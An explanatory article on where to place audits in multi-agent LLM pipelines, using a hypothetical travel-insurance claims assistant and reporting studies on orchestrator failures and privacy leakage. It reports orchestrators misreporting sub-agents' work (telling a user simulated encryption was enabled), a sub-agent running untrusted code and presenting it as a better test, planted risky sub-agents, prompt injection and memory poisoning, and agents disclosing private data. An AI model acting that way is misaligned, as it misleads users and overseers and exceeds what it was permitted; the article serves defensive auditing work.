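# Auditing every response in multi-agent LLM pipelines, and where the audits should sit

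## What is a multi-agent pipeline, and what does auditing a response mean?

A multi-agent pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents share the work on a request and produce one answer. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and has its own instructions and its own access to outside software. Companies use these pipelines for tasks such as web research, customer service and insurance claims. Auditing a response means checking the answer, or the work behind it, against a standard such as factual accuracy or the company's own rules. The operator can run one check on the finished answer or several along the way. Checks take time and money, and they sometimes flag work that was fine, so the operator has to choose where to put them.

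### The parts of a pipeline

According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent consists of a model, the tools it can use and the instructions it follows. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as a database lookup or a payment order. Since a language model only produces text, it uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names the function and the values to pass to it. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads at its next step. Developers can write that program themselves or use a hosted service such as OpenAI's Agents API, which includes multi-agent orchestration. Either way, the program is the obvious place for a check because messages and tool calls pass through it.

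The *orchestrator* is the model or program that splits a request, assigns the parts to *sub-agents* and assembles their results into the *response*. A sub-agent is a model with its own instructions and tools that does one part of the work. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for mine dispatchers that leaves the analysis to its sub-agents. It reads a short description of each sub-agent, calls the ones it needs as it would call a tool, and writes an answer that cites the sequence of calls that produced it.

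A *delegation* is the instruction an orchestrator writes for a sub-agent, and a vague one wastes work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes early versions whose orchestrator wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains.

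A sub-agent normally works from its own *context*, the text that the surrounding program gives it. *Shared memory* is a store outside any single context that several agents can read and write. Anthropic's orchestrator also saves its plan to memory so that the plan isn't lost when the system truncates a context that grows past 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The *trace* is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results behind one response. Traces vary in how much they include. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a dashboard that shows the recorded inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard still in development, a trace records the agents the program invokes and the tools it executes, but includes the text of messages only if the operator opts in. An operator who doesn't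 opt in can learn that an agent ran, which model it ran on and how many tokens it used, but not what instructions it was given.

### Who answers the user

In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, the first design choice is which agent owns the final answer to the user. In the *manager pattern*, the orchestrator owns it. Sub-agents return their results to the orchestrator, which writes the reply. For example, it might collect Spanish, French and Italian translations of a sentence from three sub-agents and send them to the user together. In the *handoff pattern*, control passes through a *handoff*, a transfer after which another agent continues the conversation instead of the orchestrator. When a customer asks where an order is, for instance, a triage agent passes the conversation to an orders agent, which replies directly.

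In the manager pattern, the manager sends every response, so one check on its output covers them all. Any agent that takes over the conversation can reply in the handoff pattern, so a check on only the first agent's output does not cover responses from later agents. The operator needs a check on every agent that can reply, or one on the delivery channel.

### A claims assistant

For example, a hypothetical travel insurer has a claims assistant that follows the manager pattern, with an orchestrator and four sub-agents. The customer-records agent can query the customer database. The policy-terms agent can search the insurer's policy documents. The calculation agent has a calculator and can place payment orders, and the letter-writing agent has no tools. All of them can read and write a claim file, which is the pipeline's shared memory.

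A customer writes that her flight home from Lisbon left 19 hours late. She attaches receipts for a hotel room (€140) and meals (€60) and asks for her money back. The orchestrator sends her name and travel dates to the customer-records agent, which finds her policy in the database, returns the details, and writes the policy number and the version of the terms into the claim file. The policy-terms agent reads that entry, finds the matching document and returns the rule that, for delays of more than 12 hours, the insurer pays expenses up to €300, less a €50 excess that the customer bears. The calculation agent adds up the receipts, subtracts the excess and places a payment order for the remaining €150. The letter-writing agent drafts an explanation, the orchestrator combines the draft with the sum and the policy clause, and the pipeline delivers the result to the customer.

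The payment is a *side effect*, a change outside the pipeline that blocking the response does not undo. In this claim, the money is already on its way when the orchestrator starts the merge.

*How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes a similar system in real use, Allianz's Project Nemo, which has handled claims for spoiled food in Australia since July 2025. Its seven agents include a planner, a coverage agent and a payout agent. An audit agent reviews the process at the end and summarizes the other agents' decisions, and a person then decides on the payment. Nemo is less risky than the invented assistant in one respect, because its payout agent only reports an amount and no money moves until someone has the summary.

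### Where an audit can sit

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) attaches an audit point to each transfer of information in an agent system. It defines each audit point by the record that the surrounding software should keep and the check that this record makes possible. More loosely, an *audit point* is any place in the pipeline that calls an auditor. The *auditor* gives the verdict, and can be a fixed rule, a small classifier or another language model. Many frameworks call a check attached to an agent or a tool a *guardrail*, though they differ in which guardrails they run by default.

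There are seven kinds of audit point in the claims assistant.

1. **User input.** The auditor reads the customer's message and receipts before the orchestrator does. It can stop an off-topic request, or a *prompt injection*, which is text planted in the material in the hope that a model will take it for a command.
2. **Delegation.** The auditor compares the orchestrator's instruction with the request. Did both receipts reach the calculation agent? A simple rule can also confirm that a sub-agent receives no permissions beyond those of the agent delegating to it.
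3. **Sub-agent return.** *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) gives this job to the orchestrator itself. Its prompt requires the model to judge each return strictly against the instructions, and to reject extracted data that do not appear in the source material.
4. **Tool call.** The auditor examines the call before the software runs it. One baseline in *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) has the same model propose an action and then review it, including whether every identifier and amount matches the conversation so far.
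5. **Memory write.** An entry in the claim file can mislead every agent that reads it later. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to memory and recalled them on other websites.
6. **Merge.** The auditor needs both the separate returns and the combined text. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) places probes at this step for contradictions that the merging agent ignored and minority opinions that it suppressed.
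7. **Final response.** The auditor reads what the customer is about to receive.

The order of the middle steps can vary, since a sub-agent can call tools and write to memory several times before it returns anything. A *final audit* checks the assembled response after orchestration and before delivery, and a *step audit* checks anything earlier. Even the Lisbon claim, which is very simple, has sixteen points that could be audited: the input, four delegations, four returns, four tool calls, one memory write, the merge and the final response.

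### What happens after a verdict

If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the item passes and the pipeline continues. Otherwise the operator chooses how to react, and published systems differ quite a lot in how harsh the reaction is.

The simplest option is to block the action. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an auditor labels a pending action benign, suspicious or malicious. Once the auditor has flagged an agent, the framework blocks the action, terminates the agent and keeps the explanation and supporting records as an incident report. That suits an agent that may be working against its operator, but it would be excessive for a sub-agent that misread a receipt, and rewriting the response makes more sense there.

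In *MASRubric*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) block a message only after attempts to revise it fail. Their auditor checks each message between agents against a list of known pitfalls and computes the share of criteria it satisfies, so one violation among five criteria gives a score of 0.8. The system sends messages that reach a set threshold and returns the rest, with reasons, to the agents that wrote them. After a fixed number of failed revisions, it withholds the message from the other agents. An auditor can instead write the correction itself, as the baseline in *No Action Without a NOD* allows, but then nobody has checked the correction. Some failures, such as network timeouts, need only a rerun of the same request. The prompt in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* separates these from errors such as wrong arithmetic, which a rerun probably wouldn't fix.

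A third reaction is to send the case to a person. OpenAI recommends this when an agent exceeds its retry limit, or when an action, such as a large refund, is sensitive, irreversible or expensive.

Finally, *rollback* means discarding the output of a failed step and any work that depends on it, then running those steps again. If the policy-terms agent returned the wrong excess, the insurer would keep the database lookup and redo the terms, the calculation and the letter. *BRA-Audit* (2026) treats the outputs of earlier audit points as trusted, so the pipeline need not restart from the beginning.

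Rolling back a response takes more than deleting its text. Removing a message from the context does not recall a payment order, and it may not clear the model's working state, because the server running the model can keep intermediate results from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on seven families of open-weight models in which these stored results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored state fixed all 25.

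### Audits before delivery, log reviews and company audits

A final audit runs while the customer is still waiting, so it can change the response she receives. A later review of the logs comes too late for that, but the reviewer may know things that no auditor could have known at the time. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes management dashboards that compare the output of its AI systems with how claims turned out. Reviewers also look for the step where a run went wrong, which is hard to automate. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of multi-agent systems, the best of three initial methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

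People who work on AI policy often use "audit" in another sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of leading AI developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor of that sort might examine whether the insurer checks its letters at all, but her job would not include approving the letter about Lisbon.

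### Counting hits and false alarms

The *detection rate* is the share of bad items that the auditor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of good items that it flags. Shah and Kathrotia tested 240 agent runs, 120 with a planted fault and 120 without. A checker using only standard trace records flagged 28 of the faulty runs and 42 of the good ones, for a detection rate of 23.3% and a false alarm rate of 35%. With the fuller records they propose, the counts were 118 and 0. They planted the faults and designed the records meant to expose them, so the second result probably overstates the method's accuracy.

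The chance that a particular alarm is right depends on how common faults are, as well as on these two rates. In that test, half the runs were faulty, and 28 of 70 alarms were right. If only one claim in a hundred were faulty, a checker with the same two rates would raise about 150 false alarms for each real fault it caught.

*Audit coverage* is the share of responses, steps or side effects that received a verdict. A coverage figure means little without its denominator. If the insurer audits every finished letter and nothing else, its coverage in the Lisbon claim is 100% of responses, one in sixteen audit points, and no side effects.

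### What an auditor can see, and what it can still stop

The usefulness of a check at a given point depends on two things. The first is what the auditor can see there. At the payment order, it can have the amount and the receipts, but the letter does not exist yet. At the end, it has the whole letter, but it has the database record behind the letter only if the operator also supplies the trace. What the auditor sees therefore depends as much on the operator's choices as on where the check sits. *BRA-Audit* gives its auditor everything that has happened since the previous audit points, not just the latest output, so it can catch a faulty agent that it never selected for a check. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* supplies a fixed number of the agent's most recent records, keeping what agents wrote in full but truncating ordinary tool output to save space.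 An auditor with that view could miss an error in the truncated part of a long policy document.

The other question is what can still be undone. The pipeline can easily replace a delegation or a draft, because each is only text. An entry in the claim file is harder to undo once other agents have read it. Tool calls range from harmless lookups to payments, which is why OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is involved. The operator can also delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which buffering external actions until a check had validated them reduced irreversible mistakes. If the insurer queues the payment order until the letter passes the final audit, blocking the letter also stops the payment. Without the queue, the last chance to stop the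 payment is at the tool call.

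## What can an audit of the final answer catch that audits of the sub-agents cannot?

Suppose the travel insurer's claims assistant receives a second claim, from a customer who fell ill, canceled a trip and wants back the €1,450 he spent on flights and a hotel. The customer-records agent finds his policy and reports that it lapsed three weeks before he fell ill. The policy-terms agent returns the cancellation rule, under which the insurer pays up to €2,000, less a €50 excess. The calculation agent subtracts the excess and returns €1,400. The letter-writing agent drafts a clear explanation of the rule, and the orchestrator combines these results into a letter that promises him €1,400.

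A step audit of each return would find nothing wrong, because the policy did lapse, the terms do set that limit, and the sum is correct. The orchestrator introduces the mistake when it leaves the lapse out of the letter. A final audit can catch the omission by comparing the letter with the returns. An audit of the letter alone would probably miss it, since the explanation is plausible and the sum is correct.

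Checks on separate returns can't replace this comparison, because each one compares a return only with its own source or instructions. Whether the customer should get the money depends on the returns taken together. The insurer could catch the lapse earlier by widening a step audit, for example by also giving the customer's record to the auditor of the calculation. But the orchestrator writes the letter after the last sub-agent has returned, so it could still get the letter wrong.

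### What can go wrong in assembly

An audit of the final answer can catch the orchestrator dropping a sub-agent's caveat. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked for an automated backup system. The sub-agent that built it admitted that it had only simulated the encryption and the cloud copy, but the orchestrator told the user that both features were enabled. An auditor checking the sub-agent's report for honesty would have had no reason to object.

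Returns can also contradict each other even when each one matches its source. If the insurer's database gives 3 May as the departure date and the airline's letter gives 4 May, two sub-agents can quote them correctly and disagree. Someone has to compare the returns to find the conflict. In another run that Mao and colleagues describe, one sub-agent claimed to have made a script read-only, but a second checked the file and found that the first had not. The orchestrator had both returns, so it got a third sub-agent to make the change and a fourth to confirm it.

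An audit of the final answer can catch a response that is accurate but answers the wrong question. If a customer asks how to appeal a rejected insurance claim, a letter that correctly explains the rejection doesn't help him. The final auditor can notice this if it has his original message. An audit of the delegations might notice it sooner, but only if the orchestrator had already changed the question when it wrote them. Mao and colleagues report a case where the question changed after delegation. An orchestrator sent one sub-agent to inspect a downloaded archive and another to install it. The first sub-agent hit a rate limit and never returned a result. The orchestrator then checked that the installed files existed, rather than whether the archive was safe, and treated the installation as a success, although the archive contained malicious code.

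This section covers two more failures in greater detail because researchers have measured them. An orchestrator can choose the wrong answer when two sub-agents disagree, and a response can disclose something private by combining facts that are harmless separately.

### Siding with the wrong sub-agent

Mao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,890 tasks from 30 security scenarios, such as a web page with planted instructions or a poisoned add-on. In each task, an orchestrator works with four sub-agents. One has a private, risky goal and the other three serve the user, so the orchestrator can in principle learn that something is wrong. The researchers also varied the labels shown to the orchestrator, so a sub-agent could appear under a different model's name. They tested 16 systems built from eight orchestrating models and three *harnesses* (the software that runs the agents and passes their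 messages), and obtained 27,826 valid runs. A language model judged the outcomes, and on the study's central measure it agreed with human experts in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs.

That measure covers only runs in which other evidence contradicted the risky sub-agent. On average across the 16 systems, in 72.0% of those runs the orchestrator still adopted the risky response or let that sub-agent carry out the work. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100%.

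In one run, a user wanted an annotated version of an old code file. The first sub-agent wrote it and checked the syntax without running the code. The second, which was meant to verify the result, ran the untrusted code and presented this as a stronger test. The orchestrator favored the second response and reported the test as good news, although the evidence on record contradicted the claim that running the file was safe. The file happened to be harmless. A final auditor with the trace could have objected to that claim, but only an audit of the tool call could have stopped the code from running.

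Consulting more sub-agents helped less than you might expect. For the eight systems on the OpenCode harness, the researchers looked at tasks where the orchestrator heard from all four sub-agents and at least one recommended something dangerous. A safer response was available in 84.0% of these tasks, but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Swapping the displayed model names after contradicting evidence had arrived raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%. Hiding the names from one orchestrator improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, though on two harnesses the score for harm at the end of the run got slightly worse. The insurer could also remove sub-agents' names from what the final auditor reads, but the researchers didn't test that.

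The researchers planted a risky sub-agent in every task, so the 72.0% is not an estimate for ordinary pipelines. A good step audit might also have flagged what that sub-agent returned. The finding still shows that an orchestrator can have the right evidence and assemble the wrong response, so an operator can't treat the merge as a check.

However, a final auditor that only compares returns with each other would often find no contradictions. On OpenCode, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence contradicting any response, even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents. In those cases, the auditor would need evidence from outside the returns, such as the database record or the file itself.

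### Harmless facts that disclose something together

Suppose a tour organizer asks why one traveler in her group received a full refund. The policy-terms agent returns a public rule that the insurer waives the excess after a hospital stay. The calculation agent returns a sum with no excess deducted. The organizer can infer from a reply containing both that the traveler was in hospital, which neither sub-agent had disclosed.

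Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, call this *compositional privacy leakage*. They gave several agents one table each, harmless on its own, and had an attacker agent question them in turn. In their main example, one table links customer numbers to names, another links them to purchases, and a third contains health conditions from insurance claims. Together the tables show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

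The researchers ran 119 scenarios that included both sensitive and legitimate inferences. When each agent reasoned step by step about its own table alone, the defense kept the secret in 31.1% of sensitive scenarios with the model Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. (The paper's abstract gives about 39% for this defense, which doesn't match any of the three. The nearest result, 39.1%, comes from Gemini agents that also had a list of sensitive combinations and a history of past queries.)

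In another defense, the agents pooled their histories of questions and answers and then voted, and any one vote could block a reply. This kept the secret in 86.5% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A single agent that voted several times without the pooled histories did about as well, at 81.1% to 97.1%. Pooling made more difference to legitimate requests. With Qwen, 70.2% of them succeeded when agents pooled their histories, compared with 57.4% when a single agent voted. The rates were 69.7% and 61.0% with Gemini, and differed by less than one point with GPT-5. An agent that sees only its own history can protect the secret by refusing more often, but it then refuses more legitimate requests too.

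This supports checking for disclosure where the pieces of information are combined, although Patil and colleagues tested agents that refuse questions, not an auditor reading a finished letter. Their attacker also started with a correct plan for combining the answers, so their leakage rates are closer to a worst case than to everyday use. A final auditor would see the combined information, at least when all the pieces are in one response. It would not see what sub-agents had disclosed to each other if none of it appeared in the letter.

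### How much the orchestrator already catches

An orchestrator that reads everything the sub-agents return does some of this checking as it writes the final answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of organizing agents across 260 combinations of model, task set and structure, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the *independent* structure, a program joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. In the *centralized* structure, an orchestrator directs the agents and combines what they return.

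The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% in the independent systems and 9.1% in the centralized ones. The rate of failures to use facts that an agent had already established was 24.1% in the independent systems and 8.3% in the centralized ones. The orchestrator also introduced new mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8%. A central orchestrator therefore prevents many assembly failures, but many remain for an auditor to find. The experiment did not test a separate final audit, so we don't know how many of the remaining failures one would catch.

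Kim and colleagues also report that independent systems amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized systems 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces, and are not ratios of wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a system's failure rate could be at most about 1.9 times as high. The paper's mean success rates imply that independent systems failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralized systems 1.01 times as often. By this measure, systems with an orchestrator avoided nearly all of the independent systems' extra failures, but did no better than a single agent. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for the other coordination measures.

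*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model to derive a limit on how much more often a team of agents fails than a single agent. Suppose *n* agents each make an error independently with probability *p*, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*, or *n* times the failure rate of one agent. With three agents and a 10% error rate, the team fails 27.1% of the time. If an orchestrator catches and repairs half of the errors, the team's failure rate falls to 14.3%.

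The model helps show what a central check is worth, but it counts only errors that are already in the returns. The canceled-trip claim had no such errors, so *p* is zero and the formula predicts an error-free letter, even though the actual letter makes the customer a promise that the insurer shouldn't keep.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark consider a similar problem, in which a program copies a file from one computer to another. The disk can return bad data, the software can make a mistake while copying, the network can lose or alter a packet, and either computer can crash. The designer could reinforce each step, or could instead store a *checksum*, a short number computed from the file's contents, with the original. After the transfer, the second computer reads its copy back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends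 it to the first. If the two checksums match, the program declares the transfer complete. Otherwise, it starts again.

This final comparison is still needed with a more reliable network, because the disks or the copying software can also corrupt the file. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the application at the endpoints can fully guarantee a correct transfer. Lower-level checks are worthwhile when they save time or money.

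They give an example from M.I.T., where a network computed a checksum on every hop between *gateways*, the computers that connect local networks. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data in its own memory, between one hop's check and the next. Every checksum passed, but the fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts. The orchestrator's merge is vulnerable in much the same way, because audits of the sub-agents check what goes into it but not what happens inside it.

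Auditing the sub-agents can still save a lot of work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and a file of 500 almost never does. Errors accumulate in a pipeline in the same way. If each of sixteen steps went right 95% of the time and any error spoiled the letter, only 44% of letters would be right at the first attempt. The insurer could rely on the final audit alone and rerun the pipeline for each letter that failed, but catching errors at the sub-agents would probably be cheaper.

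The argument carries over less well in one respect. A checksum compares the copy with the original and almost never misses a difference, but the claims assistant's auditor has no original letter to compare with and can be wrong. In file transfer, better network checks affect only the number of retries. When the final auditor is fallible, step audits also affect how many wrong letters go out. If 10% of letters contained a sub-agent's error and the final auditor caught 80% of those, 2% of all letters would go out wrong. Step audits that removed half of the errors beforehand would bring this down to 1%, provided the final auditor still caught 80% of the rest. So step audits can be worth running even when they save no reruns.

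### Pipelines that act before they answer

The file-transfer program can wait until the end to check the file because a bad copy does no harm in the meantime, but a final check comes too late for the claims assistant if the calculation agent has already ordered the €1,400 payment.

Mao and colleagues found that risks persisted much less often when the orchestrator changed course early. Among OpenCode tasks where all four sub-agents had returned and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk carried through to the end in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. Tasks with early corrections may have been easier in other ways, so timing need not explain the whole gap, but two runs of the same task show how it can matter. A user asked the system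 to install an add-on that could send data to an outside service. On one harness, the sub-agents inspected the archive first and the orchestrator refused to install it. On another, a sub-agent installed it before it had been inspected. Later checks found the problem and led to a safe configuration, but the add-on stayed on the machine.

This is consistent with the end-to-end argument, because Saltzer and colleagues warn that a designer must identify the ends carefully. They note that in a live phone call, playing slightly damaged sound is better than waiting for a perfect copy, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy is worth a delay. The right check therefore depends on what people will do with the result. The claims assistant has two ends, the customer who reads the letter and the bank that receives the payment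 order, and an audit of the letter covers only the customer's end.

One remedy is to make the two ends wait for the same verdict. Saltzer and colleagues describe the *two-phase commit* for actions that should happen only if others succeed. Every participant prepares its part and reports that it is ready, and a coordinator then tells them all to go ahead. The insurer's payment queue would be a simple version of this, with the final auditor as the coordinator.

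Some actions can't wait for the final audit, because a later step needs their result. If the assistant rebooks a stranded traveler, the letter has to include the new flight number. The audit then has to happen at the tool call, and the auditor needs the other sub-agents' outputs as well as the call. In the canceled-trip claim, an auditor with only the receipts, the rule and the amount would have approved the €1,400. The customer-records agent's output would have given it a reason to stop the payment.

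## What does an audit of the final answer miss?

A final audit can fail because the response shows no sign of what went wrong, or because the harm was done before there was a response to check. Suppose a traveler falls ill abroad and claims for a €690 hospital bill. The calculation agent needs only the amount, but the customer-records agent passes it her whole medical file, which includes an old diagnosis of depression. The calculation agent subtracts the €50 excess and orders a payment of €640. The letter she receives mentions only the bill, the excess and the payment. An auditor that reads only the letter will correctly pass it and miss the disclosure of her medical file.

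### Information that moves between agents

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe the same pattern in healthcare workflows they audited. A scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. An ordinary bug can cause something similar. *Scriptorium* (2026) describes a seven-agent library search platform whose developers kept two copies of the orchestrator, one on the server and one in the browser. The copies diverged, and at one point the browser copy passed every agent the same broad context instead of the part meant for that agent.

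To measure how common such leaks are, El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, of which the task needs three. Two experts in each domain judged which fields were necessary. Each of five models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. After the researchers excluded timeouts and incomplete recordings, 4,979 pairs of runs remained, and the paper counts each pair as one trace.

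The benchmark defines seven channels through which data can leak: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produce. The full experiment covers only the final output, messages and shared memory. The detector first searches for unique markers planted in the private data, then for recognizable formats such as credit card numbers. Finally, a small language model judges whether the text discloses a private field in different words. On 1,000 labeled segments, the marker and format searches alone found 18% of the leaks. Adding the language model raised this to 93.4%, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. An expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and agreed with 94 of them.

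In the two-agent version, private information leaked in 27.2% of final outputs, 68.8% of messages between agents, and 46.7% of shared memory traces. When a single agent did the same tasks, 43.2% of its final outputs leaked. A company that compared only final outputs would conclude that splitting the work had improved privacy. The researchers warn that the lower rate in final outputs may be partly due to the more structured prompts in the two-agent version.

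### What the 41.7% counts

An audit of only the final output would miss about 60% of the traces that leaked. Of the 4,979 traces, 68.9% leaked somewhere, and in 2,076 (41.7%) a message or the shared memory leaked while the final output was clean. The paper's abstract gives 41.7% as the share of violations that output-only audits miss, but it is a share of all traces, including those with no leak.

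Even this assumes an auditor that catches every leak in the output. It also counts traces rather than leaked fields, so a trace counts as caught if its output leaked anything, even if its messages leaked much more.

The share missed varies a lot between models. The last column shows the fraction of all leaking traces that had an internal leak but a clean output.

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Clean output, internal leak | Leaking traces that an output audit misses |
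|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least on both channels, but an output audit would miss a larger share of its leaks than of any other tested model's. So a long record of final answers without leaks is weak evidence that the messages between agents had none.

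An equally good audit of the messages would have flagged nearly every leaking trace, since only 0.1% of traces leaked somewhere else but not in the messages. No trace leaked through shared memory alone. That may not hold in other systems. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measures what can be recovered from each visible channel and describes memory as a near-saturated high-risk case.

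Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack, about as often as in traces with one, so attacks don't explain the high rates. In a smaller attack-free test of four agent frameworks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The paper attributes the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the 69.3%. In another set of attack-free scenarios, used to test defenses, final outputs leaked more often than internal channels (48% versus 31%). The size and even the direction of the gap between internal and final-output leaks seem to depend on the scenarios.

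*Loose Lips* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks such as AgentLeak don't separate the effects of dialogue, model capability and agent role. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), by AgentLeak's creators, tried to isolate one possible cause by telling four models in 222 scenarios that the recipient was either a human or an AI agent. When replying in plain text, the models leaked 83.3% of the time to a recipient described as human and 94.8% of the time to one described as an agent. The difference almost vanished when they had to reply in JSON, a structured data format. A follow-up test found the effect on GPT-4o but not on Llama 3.3 70B. Describing the recipient as a human engineer also made GPT-4o disclose more, so the technical setting may matter as much as the machine recipient.

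### Does sharing inside one system count as a leak?

AgentLeak applies a standard of *data minimization*, under which an agent may share a field only if the task requires it. The depression diagnosis would count as a leak as soon as it reached the calculation agent, even if nobody outside the insurer saw it. The paper isn't fully consistent about how strict this standard is. In the main text, the rules can permit a field on some internal channels, but a table of definitions classifies all the private data as unauthorized for internal sharing. On that stricter reading, part of the gap in leakage between messages and outputs would follow from the definition.

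El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that sharing unneeded data between agents can break the minimization rule even when one company runs the whole system and nothing has leaked. They distinguish this from a breach, in which someone unauthorized gets the data, and claim to measure only the broken rule and the conditions that make a breach more likely. For example, extra copies of the diagnosis can end up in logs, and anyone who compromises the calculation agent gets the medical file as well. They add that the rule can have legal force, because Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to build data protection into their systems. They accept that the extra sharing may be tolerable if a company fully trusts its agents and secures its logs.

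This is a reasonable reply, but it means we can infer little from the 60% about how often customers come to harm. The figure is the share of rule-breaking traces that an output audit misses.

### Results on newer models

AgentLeak tested five models, all from 2024. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reused 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios with newer models, added agents to the original pair, and checked whether each recipient was authorized to have the data. In runs without an attack, GPT-5-mini disclosed a protected value to an unauthorized added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios, depending on how the agents were connected. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 9.3% to 11.5%. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded criminal histories 63.6% of the time.

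The choice of framework made an even bigger difference. With the same model, Qwen3-32B, the leak rate ranged from 0.3% on Google's ADK to 43.4% on AutoGen. Across eight frameworks, outputs to the user leaked much less than tool calls or messages between agents, so a final audit still covers only the channel where leaks are rarest.

Judging each disclosure by its recipient partly answers the objection about sharing inside one system. But Ogundoyin and Ikram gave the agents they added no permissions, so any protected value that reached one of them counted as an unauthorized disclosure. A real company would probably authorize some of those agents.

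In one study, when a scripted turn asked an agent to confirm a detail, the protected value leaked 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. An auditor that checks facts by questioning the sub-agents could therefore spread the data it is meant to protect.

### Side effects that come before the answer

By the time the traveler's letter is ready, the €640 payment has gone out. The insurer could ask for the money back, but if the calculation agent also put her diagnosis in the payment reference, the insurer couldn't undo the disclosure to the bank's staff.

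AgentLeak includes a smaller test of this kind of disclosure, with 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. The researchers also built a three-agent investment adviser with deliberate flaws, including a compliance check that told the agents to verify a client's bank account number with the calculator. In one run on each of the five models, no final output leaked client data, but four models put client data into a tool call.

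Current models also disclose private information through their actions. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested single agents with access to applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp, where an agent can leak information by sending a message or sharing a document. In one example, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra discloses a background-check record to the hiring manager. The share of tasks with at least one forbidden disclosure ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK. The agents completed 93.8% to 99.3% of the tasks, so an audit that checked only task completion would have passed nearly all of them.

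These rates are high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also ran every task five times, and the share of tasks with a leak in at least one run was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than the share with a leak in the first run. An agent that passes a test of the payment step can therefore still leak at the next payment, so an operator that wants to stop such disclosures has to check each call as it happens.

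### Evidence lost in a summary

In the canceled-trip claim, the final auditor could catch that the letter left out the lapse because it had the sub-agents' returns. If it had only the orchestrator's summary, and the summary also left out the lapse, the letter would match all the evidence the auditor had.

Orchestrators often work from summaries to save space. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) proposes an orchestrator that keeps a short status entry for each agent, with at most 100 tokens on the agent's latest output. Suppose the sixth page of the hospital's report notes that the traveler had the same symptoms before she bought her policy. That could decide whether the insurer owes her anything, but a 100-token summary might include only the hospital's confirmation of her stay and the amount of the bill.

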